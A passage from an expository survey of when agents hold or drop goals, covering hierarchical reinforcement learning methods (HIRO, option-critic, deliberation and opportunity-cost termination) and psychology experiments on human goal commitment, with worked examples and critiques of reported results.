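The stored number has to change at every step for the goal to stay the same. An agent whose subgoals are directions could copy the number unchanged. *Hierarchical Policy Learning is Sensitive to Goal Space Design* (Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues, 2019) mentions one such system, FeUdal networks, whose lower level treats each subgoal as a direction in an abstract space that the network has learned. A direction has no target to reach, so only the upper level can end the subgoal.

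The length of a fixed interval doesn't depend on the robot's progress. If HIRO's robot reaches its target after five steps of a ten-step interval, the reward keeps it there for the other five. If it is one step short when the interval ends, the upper level may send it elsewhere. The value of the same subgoal in the same position can therefore depend on how much of the interval is left. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) accounts for this by using the time remaining to work out whether the agent will still be pursuing the subgoal or will have returned control to the upper level.

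HIRO also rewrites old subgoals in the stored experience it partly learns from. The lower level improves during training, so a subgoal that once made the robot stumble may now make it walk steadily. To keep the old experience usable, HIRO replaces the stored subgoal with whichever of ten candidates would make the current lower level most likely to repeat the recorded movements. The rewritten subgoals are useful for training but aren't a reliable record of what the robot was trying to do at the time.

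### Hierarchical active inference

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, explains goal-directed behaviour without appealing to rewards. The agent has a model that predicts what the agent will sense, and the agent acts partly to make those predictions come true. For example, a person whose model predicts a body temperature of 37°C will shiver or put on a coat when their temperature starts to drop below that.

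In the hierarchical version, the upper levels of the model change more slowly than the lower ones. While someone makes tea, the upper level might stay in the state "making tea" for five minutes. During that time, the level below predicts a full kettle, then boiling water, then a cup with a teabag in it, and acts to bring each about. The upper state works as a goal for the level below because it stays constant and determines what that level predicts.

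In this theory, an agent partly infers its plan from what has happened, so it can drop a goal because of evidence against it. In a simplified version of the line, the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to "I am heading for +10" and 0.1 to "I am heading for −10". A gust then blows it back to −2. Suppose being at −2 is four times as likely if it is heading for −10 as if it is heading for +10. The odds that it is heading for +10 fall from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 0.69, so it carries on to the right. After a second equally surprising gust, the odds are 9:16, a probability of 0.36, and it turns round. In full models, the agent also considers how well each plan is likely to turn out.

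A slow state that stays constant isn't always a goal. *When to Re-Plan* builds on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a neural network for solving puzzles that has a fast internal state and a slow one. The slow state typically changes only every second step. It influences the fast state, but nothing in the network rewards the fast state for achieving anything. *When to Re-Plan* adds a separate subgoal and a training signal that rewards the fast state for moving in the subgoal's direction.

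### What keeps the top level steady

In HIRO, the subgoal stays fixed for $c$ steps because the upper level doesn't act in between. Suppose $c$ is 10 and a third level gives the upper level a new goal every 100 steps. The upper level's goal then stays fixed between updates for the same reason. A fourth level, choosing every 1,000 steps, would keep the third level's goal fixed, but something would still have to keep the fourth level's goal fixed. If every level depends on a slower one to hold its goal, the top level's goal has nothing to hold it.

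Many designers avoid the problem by supplying the top goal from outside. In *S3* (2026), the training program draws a task goal at the start of each episode and adds it to the state the agent observes. The upper level changes its subgoals every $c$ steps but can't change the task goal, which is effectively part of its environment. Dwiel and colleagues also give their agent's overall goal to its top level as an input.

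HIRO's upper level learns from the environment's reward and stores no goal. In the mazes, it is rewarded for approaching a target location. Its subgoals keep leading the same way because the reward rule stays the same, much as the maximiser on the line keeps walking right because +10 keeps ranking best. Relying on a fixed reward rule works less well for an agent whose needs drain and refill.

The episode's length can also limit how many times the top level chooses a goal. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the top level chooses every 1,000 steps, it chooses only once. An agent that runs for years has no such limit.

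Options show that a level can persist without a slower level above it. An option with a 10% chance of stopping at each step lasts ten steps on average because the agent remembers it and has a rule for when to replace it. A top level could hold its own goal in the same way, and the series of levels would then end with a fixed rule rather than another goal. Some agents learn this rule, so it can change too, but usually over many episodes.

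The top level is committed only if it stores its own goal. The lower level may be just as steady even if the top level stores no goal, and that steadiness doesn't settle whether the subgoals are the lower level's own.

### Does holding goals longer help?

An agent that sees the full state of its world doesn't need options or subgoals to behave as well as possible. Klissarov and colleagues point out that the best policy can always choose single actions, and that restricting an agent to a fixed set of options may rule that policy out. For example, a robot limited to a fixed door-opening skill can fail at a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. For such agents, a hierarchy can therefore help only by making a good policy easier to learn or compute.

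*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examines where the benefit of hierarchy comes from, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot has to get through a maze or push a block. HIRO did well on them, while "flat" agents, which have no upper level, made almost no progress.

HIRO normally holds each subgoal for ten steps while the robot gathers experience, and trains the upper level on ten-step stretches of that experience. Nachum and colleagues varied the two lengths separately. In training, all stretches longer than one step worked about equally well. In gathering experience, holding each subgoal for longer tended to help on three of the four tasks. But even a robot given a new subgoal at every step often made some progress, so the length of the interval couldn't explain the whole difference from the flat agents.

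They then trained a flat agent partly on experience that HIRO had gathered. It did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, provided its training also added up rewards over several steps. This suggests that the flat agents had failed mainly because they never came across useful experience to learn from.

Holding a choice for several steps helps an agent find such things because it takes the agent further. If an agent on an endless line picks left or right at random before every step, its typical distance from the start after 100 steps is $\sqrt{100}$, or 10. If it picks at random only once every ten steps, it makes ten moves of ten steps each, and its typical distance is $10\sqrt{10}$, about 32.

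Nachum and colleagues confirmed this by building explorers without a hierarchy. One explorer used five flat agents trained to maximise the same reward, with a randomly chosen agent in control for several steps at a time. It matched HIRO on three of the four tasks and usually did much better when each agent kept control for more than one step. None of the five agents had a subgoal, so an agent can get this benefit by keeping to one way of behaving for a while, without holding a goal.

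Later work suggests that exploration is only part of the explanation. In *HIQL*, Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) trained agents entirely on recorded data, so the agents did no exploring. Their two-level agent still reached the goal 88% of the time in a large maze, compared with 51% for a similar flat agent.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage of hierarchy with an agent that must step left or right along a line. It estimates its distance from the goal, with errors proportional to that distance. If the goal is 100 steps away and errors are about 10%, a flat agent compares positions 99 and 101 steps from the goal. The difference is 2, but each estimate is typically off by about 10, so the agent steps the wrong way 44% of the time.

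A two-level agent first compares subgoals ten steps to either side, which are 90 and 110 steps from the goal. The errors are still about 10, but the difference is now 20. It then looks for the best step towards the chosen subgoal and compares distances of 9 and 11, with errors of only about 1. In general, write $e(n)$ for the chance of stepping the wrong way when the target is $n$ steps away and the errors have relative size $\sigma$:

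$$e(n) = \Phi\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n^2+1}}\Big)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A flat agent whose goal is $T$ steps away errs with probability $e(T)$. If subgoals are $k$ steps away, choosing between them is as hard as choosing a single step towards a goal $T/k$ steps away, so a two-level agent errs with probability at most $e(T/k) + e(k)$. In this example both terms are $e(10)$, about 8%, so the bound is about 16%.

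In this analysis, the agent picks a new subgoal at every step. The benefit comes from splitting one hard comparison into two easier ones, and it doesn't require the agent to keep a subgoal from one step to the next.

Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, doubted that clearer comparisons fully explained the advantage of hierarchical agents. When they used subgoals to improve a flat agent's estimates during training, it reached the goal in a large maze 55% of the time, compared with 16% for a basic flat agent and 90% for HIQL. They found a further reason in the data. Recorded actions are more often good ways to reach nearby goals than distant ones, so an agent that trains on nearby goals has better examples to learn from. They then trained a flat agent to imitate one that had practised on nearby goals. The new agent matched or beat the hierarchical methods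 they tested, although it used no subgoals when it ran.

Hierarchical agents have since outperformed flat ones again on some tasks. *HorizonFlow* (Oh, Jang and Lee, 2026) compares several methods on nine simulated navigation tasks. HIQL succeeds 65% of the time and Zhou and Kao's flat agent 75%. The paper's own method, also called HorizonFlow, plans a route of subgoals and then the movements towards the next one, and it succeeds 94% of the time. Without its two levels, its success rate falls to 43%.

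HorizonFlow's success rate depends little on how long it holds each subgoal. Its training data places subgoals a fixed number of steps apart. Success stayed at about 94% whether the agent revised its route after an eighth of that spacing or after half of it, and fell to 92% when it waited for the full spacing. Oh and colleagues suggest that the agent had sometimes reached its subgoal before then and had nothing further to aim at.

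*When to Re-Plan* found a larger effect in its puzzle-solving network. Without subgoals, the network's prediction error during training was 1.640. Setting a new subgoal at every step raised the error to 1.674, while holding each subgoal for three steps lowered it to 1.544. The error stayed below 1.6 for longer periods of up to eight steps. The paper concludes that changing subgoals too often is worse than holding them too long.

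The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from those figures. Over five runs, the error with three-step subgoals averaged 1.595, with a standard deviation of 0.045. That average is only one standard deviation below the single figure for the network without subgoals. On a separate set of puzzles, the error fell from 2.316 to 2.308.

If both results hold up, they may differ because of how well successive subgoals agree. HorizonFlow plans every route to the same final destination, so a new subgoal usually points in much the same direction as the old one, and switching does little harm. The puzzle network has no destination to keep its subgoals consistent, so each new one may send it in a different direction. The maximiser and the reselector on the line differ in the same way, since both choose at every step but only the maximiser's choices agree. HorizonFlow's tests also took place in worlds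 where the same action always has the same result, so they don't show how long to hold a subgoal when the world changes unexpectedly.

Holding on to planned movements was far more harmful than holding on to subgoals. HorizonFlow normally plans a sequence of movements, makes only the first, and plans again. When it made more of the planned movements before planning again, its success rate fell from 94% to as low as 57%. Most of the drop came from the humanoid tasks and the four-legged robot's largest maze, where small movement errors probably build up quickly. This supports Singh's view that a rational agent shouldn't be more committed to its means than to its ends.

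## How learning agents decide when to drop a goal

A designer can set an option's termination function by hand, for example as a 10% chance of stopping at each step. An agent can also learn the function from experience, but it then needs a standard for when stopping is better than carrying on. The obvious standard is to stop the current option whenever choosing again has a higher expected value.

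### The interruption theorem

Engineers often have several ready-made controllers, each good at one subtask, and must decide when a robot should switch between them. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues stated an early version of a theorem about this problem. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave the full version for options.

Take an agent that follows every option to its end. Write $Q(s,o)$ for the value of being in state $s$ with option $o$ running, and $V(s)$ for the value of letting the upper level choose again in $s$. Now change one thing: the agent stops $o$ early wherever

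$$Q(s,o) < V(s).$$

By the theorem, this change never lowers the value of any state, and it raises the value of every state from which the agent has some chance of interrupting an option.

To see why, suppose the agent may interrupt only once and must then follow every option to its end. Until it interrupts, it behaves like an agent that never does. When it interrupts, it exchanges $Q(s,o)$ for the larger $V(s)$, so the interruption can't make it worse off. The same argument applies to a second interruption and to each one after that, so the agent is no worse off when it may interrupt any number of times.

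On the line from the opening example, an agent heading for +10 has a $Q$ of 0.886 after a gust blows it back to −2. If the upper level picks the nearer goal, $V$ is 0.923, so the agent turns round, as the maximiser would. The theorem holds even if the upper level chooses poorly. If it tosses a coin, $V$ at −2 is the average of the two values, 0.905. An agent heading right then tosses again, while one heading left keeps going. The reselector does so badly because it also tosses again when it is already heading the better way.

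Sutton and colleagues illustrate the gain from interruption with an agent that crosses a plane using seven options, each of which takes it straight to one landmark. If the agent must reach each landmark before switching options, its best route takes 600 steps. If it can interrupt an option early, it cuts the corners and takes 474. The best possible route without options takes 425, so interruption eliminates most of the extra steps.

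The theorem implies that if an agent's values are correct and comparing them takes no effort, the agent can only lose value by keeping an option when choosing again is worth more. Commitment can therefore help only if one of these assumptions fails, because comparing options takes effort, for example, or because the values contain errors. Sutton and colleagues argue that the effort is usually small, since an agent that has already computed its values only needs to look them up. They also argue that options remain useful even to an agent that interrupts at every step, because planning with options can make the values much quicker to compute.

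### Why learned options shrink

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, turned the interruption rule into a learning rule. Their agent learns its options' inner policies and termination functions together, using only the reward from the task. For the termination function, the key quantity is the option's *advantage*,

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s).$$

If $\vartheta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine $\beta$, each learning step changes them in the direction

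$$-\frac{\partial \beta(s,o)}{\partial \vartheta}\, A(s,o).$$

A negative advantage therefore makes the option more likely to stop in that state, and a positive one makes it less likely to.

The advantage is rarely positive. If the upper level always picks the best option, $V(s)$ is the highest of the $Q$ values, so no option can have an advantage above 0. Suppose two options are equally good, but noise makes the agent's estimates of them differ by 0.02. When the current option looks worse, its advantage is −0.02 and the probability of stopping rises, but when it looks better, its advantage is 0 and the probability stays the same. The noise can therefore only raise the probability. In *The Termination Critic*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) name such noise as one reason options collapse into single actions late in training.

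The reward does not counteract this shrinking, because an agent can in theory solve any of these tasks by choosing single actions. Bacon and colleagues noticed the shrinking in their Atari experiments and added 0.01 to the advantage to counter it. When Harb and colleagues trained Atari agents without any such correction, the probability of stopping soon reached 100%.

Options can become shorter without hurting performance. Agents of this kind reach a goal faster when they have more options, and in one test this held even when no option lasted more than a step. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, ran the test in Four Rooms, a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. When the agents learned when to end each option, the average number of steps to the goal fell from 962.5 with one option to 117.4 with eight. When every option had to end after a single step, the average fell almost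 exactly as much, from 963.2 to 122.5.

Liu and Jing trace the improvement to a fault in the inner policies, which settle on the first action that looks good in a state. With eight options, all of them are less likely to have settled on a bad action in the same state. When the agents tried random actions more often during training, they needed only one option to reach the goal in 36.5 steps.

They also found that learned termination can hinder exploration. Suppose option X looks worth 0.5, while option Y is worth 0.6 but looks worth 0.4 after an unlucky trial. An upper level that explores would try Y again now and then, but it can't if X keeps running because it looks better. In the version of Four Rooms that gives a reward only at the goal, agents with two options took 12% to 24% fewer steps with learned termination than with forced termination. Agents with eight options, which have more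 to explore, took 11% to 37% more steps with learned termination.

### A price for switching

Harb and colleagues countered the shrinking by penalizing the agent by $\eta$ whenever an option ends, even if the upper level picks the same one again. They call this penalty a deliberation cost because they assume that choosing an option takes computing time and following one takes very little.

Longer options spread this cost over more steps. Let $\kappa$ be the probability that an option continues at each step. The chance that it is still running after $t$ steps is $\kappa^t$, so its expected duration, with later steps discounted, is

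$$1 + \gamma\kappa + (\gamma\kappa)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma\kappa}.$$

If the agent pays $\eta$ once per option, the average cost per step is $\eta$ divided by this duration, or $(1 - \gamma\kappa)\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.02$:

| Chance of continuing, $\kappa$ | Discounted duration | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0200 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0101 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 0.0022 |
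| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.0004 |

Lengthening an option from one step to nine saves about 0.018 per step, and lengthening it further to fifty saves less than 0.002 more.

The cost also changes when an option should end. On entering a state, the agent continues with probability $1 - \beta$ and gets $Q$, or stops with probability $\beta$, pays $\eta$ and gets $V$. On average it gets

$$(1-\beta)\,Q + \beta\,(V - \eta) = Q - \beta\,(A + \eta).$$

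Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if $A + \eta$ is negative, meaning choosing again must beat the current option by more than $\eta$. In the learning rule, $A + \eta$ replaces $A$.

At −2 on the line, the advantage of carrying on to the right is −0.036. Adding $\eta = 0.02$ gives −0.016, and the agent learns to turn round. Adding $\eta = 0.05$ gives +0.014, and the agent learns to walk the twelve steps. At −9, the advantage is −0.164, and both agents turn round.

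The margin also protects against errors. At +1, an error of just over 0.018 was enough to reverse the maximiser's choice, but with $\eta = 0.02$ the error would have to exceed 0.038. Harb and colleagues mention this as a second reason for the margin, besides the computation that deliberation takes.

In Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the agent with a switching cost kept its options along the corridors and ended them at intersections. Its score rose from 512 without the cost to 880 with $\eta = 0.02$. In another game, Hero, the score rose from 2,625 to 20,100. But the right size of the cost was hard to find. Raising $\eta$ to 0.03 cut the Hero score to 13,490. In a second version, where the agent also took future switching costs into account, a cost of 0.005 cut the Hero score to 0. The published table has one score per setting and no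 measure of spread, so some of this variation may be chance.

*The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* treats an option's duration as a trade-off between switching costs and planning accuracy. Longer options reduce switching costs, but an agent that plans with an imperfect model of the world makes small errors at each step, and these build up while an option runs. The paper derives the best probability of stopping from the size of the switching cost and the size of the errors, so a designer who knows both would not have to guess.

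### Comparing η with the Tileworld threshold

In Tileworld, the agent reconsidered its current hole when a new one was worth over $v$ points more. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) similarly describes $\eta$ as how much better another option must be to replace the current one. Both numbers depend on the scale of the rewards, so if a designer doubles every reward and leaves $v$ or $\eta$ alone, the agent becomes less committed.

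But $\eta$ applies to an option's whole value, including the distance to its reward, while $v$ applies only to points. A margin on value can therefore separate holes B and C, which no setting of $v$ could. The likely values were 1.00 for the current hole A, 0.56 for B and 2.25 for C, so any margin below 1.25 lets the agent switch to C, and no positive margin lets it switch to B.

The point of $v$ was to save the agent from working out values it doesn't need, but applying $\eta$ requires those values. An agent that computed them at every step would already have done the thinking that the cost was meant to discourage. Cariani raised the same problem about an override that compares overall desirability.

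A learning agent avoids the problem by making the comparison during training. It stores the result in $\beta$, so when it acts it only has to look up the probability of stopping in its current state. This works as long as the world stays as it was in training. If a goal moves, the stored probabilities are out of date, and the agent has to learn new ones.

### Costs based on predictability and duration

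The Termination Critic, by Harutyunyan and colleagues, does not use value to decide when an option should stop. Reward still shapes what the agent does within each option, but the termination function is trained to make the state where the option ends as predictable as possible. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable that state is. It is zero if the option always ends in the same state, such as one doorway, and grows as the endings spread out. An option that is equally likely to end in any of four squares has an entropy of 2 bits.

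Any single end state would score equally well on this measure. In practice, the method tends to select states that the agent visits often. In a version of Four Rooms where the goal moved every 20 episodes, the resulting options ended in small, distinct regions, and the agents learned faster than agents with a switching cost, which often learned to end options everywhere or nowhere.

An agent with such options is strongly committed to its goal. If it has learned to end "go right" only at +10, it continues even when a gust blows it back to −2 or −9, however much better the other goal has become. The method assumes that every option can reach a state where it may stop, so it doesn't handle cases where that state has become unreachable.

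Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, kept the switching cost but tied it to how long the agent has stayed with an option. If $n$ counts that time, the cost is

$$\eta = \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

The margin needed to switch goals starts at 1, falls to 0.5 when $n$ is 1 and reaches 0.1 when $n$ is 9. The designer doesn't have to tune it, and an agent that has just chosen a goal is slow to switch. On the line, however, no two values can differ by as much as 1, so the agent cannot drop a newly chosen goal. The agent at −2 would turn round only when $n$ reached 27, and by then it would normally have arrived.

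Leal and colleagues' method earned higher rewards than the original option-critic in four simulated control tasks. The largest gain was for a four-legged robot, whose average reward rose from 681 to 1,287. They didn't compare their method with a fixed switching cost, so the results don't show that the cost should depend on time. They also warn that an agent may come to rely too heavily on one option.

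### Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic

Time spent on an option is a poor guide to whether the option is still worth keeping. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, base the cost of stopping on what the agent would lose by switching. Their target for the cost is the gap between the current option and the best of the others, or zero if another option is at least as good:

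$$y(s,o) = \max\Big\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o' \neq o} Q(s,o')\Big\}$$

At +5 on the line, heading right is worth 0.951 and heading left is worth 0.860, so the target for an agent heading right is the difference, 0.091. At −2, heading left is worth more, so the target is 0.

The agent has to learn this cost, written $C(s,o)$, for every state and option. It might seem natural to learn it in the same way as everything else, by adjusting it to raise the total return. But the return after costs is

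$$J = J_0 - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \beta_{t+1}\, C(s_{t+1}, o_t)\Big],$$

where $J_0$ is the return from rewards alone and $\beta_{t+1}$ is the probability that the option ends on arrival in $s_{t+1}$. If the agent's behaviour stays the same, raising $C$ can only lower $J$, and the best cost is zero everywhere. A driver allowed to set the size of their own parking fines would reach the same conclusion. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the cost separately, by reducing the squared difference between $C$ and the target $y$.

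The termination function then learns from the sum

$$H(s,o) = C(s,o) + \gamma A(s,o).$$

A positive $H$ makes stopping less likely, and a negative one makes it more likely. If we leave the cost out of the values for simplicity, an agent heading right at +5 has an advantage of 0 and an $H$ of 0.091, so it learns to keep going. At −2, its cost is 0 and its advantage is −0.036, so it learns to stop. This removes the fault in the original option-critic, where a clear lead over the other options did not make the best option less likely to stop.

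Ammoura and colleagues compared five versions of the option-critic in Four Rooms, each with four options. They trained each version ten times from different random starts, or *seeds*. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the seeds.

| Method | Steps to goal | Discounted return | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 0.794 ± 0.053 | 1.5 |
| Fixed cost, $\eta = 0.005$ | 33.0 ± 20.6 | 0.777 ± 0.087 | 1.7 |
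| Fixed cost, $\eta = 0.01$ | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 0.777 ± 0.050 | 2.3 |
| Duration-based cost | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 0.623 ± 0.102 | 27.3 |
| Opportunity cost | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 0.843 ± 0.032 | 3.0 |

The method with the longest options had the lowest return by a wide margin. This is probably partly because a newly chosen option starts with a cost of 1, which is as large as the reward in Four Rooms. The result shows that an agent can persist far too long, but it doesn't show that three steps is the right length.

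The opportunity-cost agent probably took shorter routes because it had learned better options or better values. It doesn't seem to have been more persistent, since it and the agent without a switching cost both kept the same option for about 3.2 steps on average. The agent without a switching cost ended 17.1 options per episode, but more than half the time it picked the same option again. It changed to a different one only 7.4 times, which divides its 26.6 steps into 8.4 stretches. The opportunity-cost agent changed options 5.0 times, which divides its 19.1 steps into 6.0 stretches.

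The second set of tests used Pinball, a simulation in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a target. After 250 episodes, the target moved. In the next ten episodes, the opportunity-cost agents reached it 52% of the time, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed cost and 15% for agents with a duration-based cost. Over the 250 episodes after the move, the success rates were 97%, 88% and 89%, in the same order. When the obstacles changed instead, the rates in the first ten episodes were 100%, 87% and 74%.

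After the target moved, success rates varied very widely around their averages, with standard deviations of 27 percentage points for the opportunity-cost agents, 38 for the fixed-cost agents and 27 for the duration-based ones. With ten seeds and ten episodes each, the fixed-cost figures are possible only if one seed succeeded every time, another succeeded eight times, and the remaining eight seeds never did. The opportunity-cost agents led the fixed-cost agents by a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so the lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

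The costs used for comparison may also have been too small to matter. Reaching the target in Pinball gives a reward of 10,000, while the fixed cost was 0.02 and the duration-based cost was at most 1. Unless the rewards were rescaled in training, both costs would have had almost no effect, and the agents that adapted slowly may have done so for reasons unrelated to commitment. The opportunity cost avoids this problem because it is the difference between two values, so it is always on the same scale as they are.

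### Is this still commitment?

Commitment, as defined at the start, may lead an agent to keep a goal it would not now choose afresh. With correct values, the opportunity-cost agent learns to continue only where its current option is better than every other, so it makes the same choices as the maximiser. It never keeps a goal it would not choose afresh, so by this definition it isn't committed.

Some commitment can survive in practice. At an exact tie, $H$ is zero and training favors neither continuing nor switching, so an agent may carry on with what it was doing. The learned cost can also lag behind the values. Ammoura and colleagues point out that after the environment changes, an old cost may still discourage the agent from dropping an option that is no longer worth keeping. This is a flaw in the method that more accurate learning would remove.

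The fixed cost $\eta$ produces limited commitment. The agent with $\eta = 0.05$ keeps going right from −2 although the other goal is better, but gives up at −9. Bratman recommends similarly limited commitment for people. Whether the agent is right to carry on from −2 depends on how long choosing again would take, since turning round is worthwhile only if that takes fewer than four steps.

The experiments in Four Rooms and Pinball could not show whether commitment saves time spent choosing, because they counted only steps and rewards. If choosing takes no time, the interruption theorem implies that the main reason to keep an option that looks worse is that the value estimates may be wrong. The opportunity-cost agent's success is therefore weak evidence against commitment in agents that need time to choose.

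The options in these experiments were also ways of behaving, not goals. The task supplied the goal, so the agent could drop an option and still try to reach the target. An agent can go further and keep a fixed aim while choosing again at every step how to pursue it. In the *option keyboard*, which Klissarov and colleagues describe, the upper level sets a list of weights for how much each of several things matters. The agent keeps these weights until the upper level changes them, but at each step it compares all its basic behaviours and takes whichever action scores best by the weights.

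## Experiments on whether people commit to goals

Psychologists can't look up when a person will drop a goal, the way a designer can for a machine, so they have to make another goal better partway through and see who switches. Cheng and colleagues did this with a hidden push in a computer game that resembles the line in the opening example.

### A push towards the other restaurant

Fifty students at Zhejiang University each used arrow keys to move a hungry figure around a 15-by-15 grid. Two restaurants were equally far from the start, between 8 and 12 steps away. The students had to reach either one as quickly as possible in the fewest steps. They knew that each step had a 10% chance of randomly moving the figure to a neighbouring square other than the one they had chosen.

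For nine rounds, the drifts were random. In the tenth, the program waited until the student first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, then moved the figure one square in the opposite direction instead. The restaurant the student had moved towards was now two steps further away than the other. On the line, this is like stepping right from 0 and landing at −1, with eleven steps to +10 and nine to −10.

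Of the 50 students, 35 still went to their original restaurant. A simulated value-maximiser with some random error in its moves never did in 50 runs. In questionnaires afterwards, no student reported suspecting that the last drift was deliberate.

A few of the random drifts happened to have similar effects. When a drift left the two restaurants equally far away, people kept their original goal in 30 of 41 trials, and the simulated maximiser did so in 26 of 52. When a drift left the original restaurant further away, people still kept it as their goal in 12 of 14 trials, and the maximiser did so in 0 of 10.

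The experiment shows a bias towards the original goal, but doesn't measure how much people would give up for it. Two steps is a small loss, and pressing the same key once more brings the figure back to the tie at 0, where continuing takes no extra steps. Some of the 35 students may have pressed "right" again before noticing the push, and so persisted without ever accepting a longer route.

The longer students took to show which restaurant they were heading for, the more likely they were to end up there, with the odds rising 22% for each extra step. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that longer deliberation strengthens commitment. But this analysis covered all ten rounds, and a student who shows a preference late has fewer steps left in which a drift could make switching sensible.

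### Closing off the alternative

In Experiment 2a, 20 students played 289 rounds on maps with barriers. Most maps had a crossroads where one path led to only one restaurant and the other kept both within reach. The two paths were equally good for reaching a restaurant quickly, so a maximiser would have no reason to prefer either. An agent that had picked a restaurant and stuck to it would also have no reason to avoid the path that kept both within reach, since it could still reach its restaurant that way.

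People tended to avoid the open path once they had walked at least two steps. They took the path that closed off an option about 65% of the time when the crossroads was two steps from the start, 86% at four steps and 80% at six. At zero or one step, they took it about 43% of the time, which was not reliably different from an even split. Cheng and colleagues call the preference for closing off an option "self-binding", after Ulysses and his mast. In the final round, a hidden push left the figure equally far from both restaurants. There, 19 of the 20 students kept their original goal, while the maximiser did so in 11 of 20 runs.

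Experiment 2b checked whether the layout of the barriers could explain the preference. Of 61 people recruited online, 31 saw crossroads like the earlier ones. The other 30 saw the same barriers with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both paths stayed open. The first group took the closed path 64% of the time at four steps and 34% at zero steps. The second group took the corresponding path 48% and 45% of the time, close to an even split, so the layout can't explain the first group's preference. The first group's lower rate at zero steps also suggests that people prefer to keep both options open until they have had time to settle on one.

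### Settling on the next goal early

Bratman's traveller can settle on Sunday's flight before deciding what to do on Saturday. Experiment 3 tested for something similar in a game like Pac-Man, in which 20 students collected dots over 315 rounds. The screen always showed two dots. When a student reached one, the other stayed in place and a new one appeared. A student who had already settled on the remaining dot should favour it over the new one.

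When the old and new dots were equally far away, students chose the old one about 57% of the time. They chose the old dot in 17% of trials where it was five steps further away than the new one, but chose the new dot in only 4% of trials where it was five steps further away. They also set off sooner towards old dots, after 353 milliseconds compared with 405 for new ones.

This is weaker evidence of commitment than the crossroads. The old dot had been on the screen throughout the previous walk, while students still had to find the new one. That difference alone could produce a small preference for the old dot and a quicker start, even if nobody had decided in advance.

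### Acting as if observed

It is odd that people playing alone avoid a path that keeps both restaurants open as options. *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people act as if someone were watching and trying to work out where they are going.

Their model begins as a maximiser that values both restaurants. After each move, it calculates how probable an observer would think each destination is. Once the two probabilities differ by more than 0.08, it picks a restaurant at random, weighted by those probabilities, and ignores the reward for the other. From then on it also gets a bonus for moves that make its goal $g$ clear. The bonus for going from square $s$ to square $s'$ is

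$$\frac{P(s' \mid s, g)}{\sum_{g'} P(s' \mid s, g')}$$

where the sum covers both restaurants. If an agent heading for restaurant A would make this move with probability 0.9, and one heading for B with probability 0.1, the bonus for an agent committed to A is 0.9. If the two probabilities are equal, the bonus is 0.5. The model therefore tends to avoid the open path, which makes its goal harder to guess.

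The model's choices at the crossroads correlated with people's at 0.98. The researchers had adjusted two of the model's parameters to match five averages, so the high correlation is less impressive. With the same settings, the model also returned to its original restaurant 90% of the time after being pushed back to a tie, which is more telling.

Human judges who watched recorded paths found people's destinations easier to guess than the maximiser's. After eight steps, the judges' average confidence in the true destination was 0.73 for people and 0.66 for the maximiser. But people's destinations would also be easy to guess if they closed off the other restaurant to avoid temptation, a motive that Cheng and colleagues consider.

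In a later paper, *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of having real people present. They repeated the hidden push in four settings, with 50 students in each.

| Setting | Students who kept the original goal |
|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 28 |
| Playing alongside a software agent they believed was a person | 44 |
| Playing alongside another person | 46 |
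| Playing alone, with someone reading a book in the room | 43 |

Having another person present clearly made a difference, even when that person was only reading. These were separate experiments, so differences between the groups of students may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

The reason company matters is less clear. Cheng and colleagues doubt that it works by making people more alert, since the students who had company took more unnecessary steps after the push. But the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in 1965 that an audience strengthens whatever response comes most readily, which makes performance worse when that response is wrong. If people's most ready response after the push is to press the same key again, an audience would increase persistence even if nobody wanted to look consistent.

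Some of the results are also hard to explain by a wish to look consistent. Students playing alongside the software agent went to a different restaurant from it in 70% of trials, although they knew both players could use the same one. They kept to their original choice 77% of the time when both players revealed their destinations at the same moment, but about 97% of the time when one player revealed first. Some students apparently changed course in full view of the agent to avoid a conflict.

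It is also uncertain whether an observer affects when people commit. *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that people committed sooner when observed, but the later paper found no difference in how soon they revealed their goal.

More than half the students persisted even in the private room. If a defender of the hypothesis explains this by saying that the students imagined an observer, then persistence in private can't count as evidence against the hypothesis, even when the persistence has some other cause.

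### Children aged five and six

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, tested whether 50 children aged five and six would settle on a later goal before reaching the first. Only the six-year-olds did. Children who committed more also used *proactive control* more, keeping a goal in mind ahead of time instead of recalling it when something goes wrong. The correlation was 0.40, so most of the variation among the children must have had other sources. *Age-related changes in the temporal dynamics of executive control* independently found that children start to shift towards proactive control at five and improve further by six.

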